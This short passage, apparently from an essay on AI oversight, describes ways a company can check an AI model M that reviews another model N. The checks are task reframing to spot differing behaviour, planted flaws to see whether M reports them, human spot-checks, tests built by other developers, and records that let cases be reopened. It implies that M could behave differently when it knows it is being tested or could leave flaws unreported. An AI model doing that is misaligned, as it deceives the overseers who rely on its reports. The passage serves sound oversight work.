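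Some of the evidence is fairly easy to collect. A company can repeat OpenAI's comparison by giving M the same task under different descriptions and looking for a gap. It can plant known flaws in a test version of N and count how many M reports, or have people redo a random sample of M's work. A model from another developer could build a second set of tests, though models trained on similar data may miss the same flaws. When one of these checks fails, the company has to reopen every case that relied on M's work, including those for models already on the market. It can do that only if it recorded which model did what, and a report about a single release is unlikely to contain that record.
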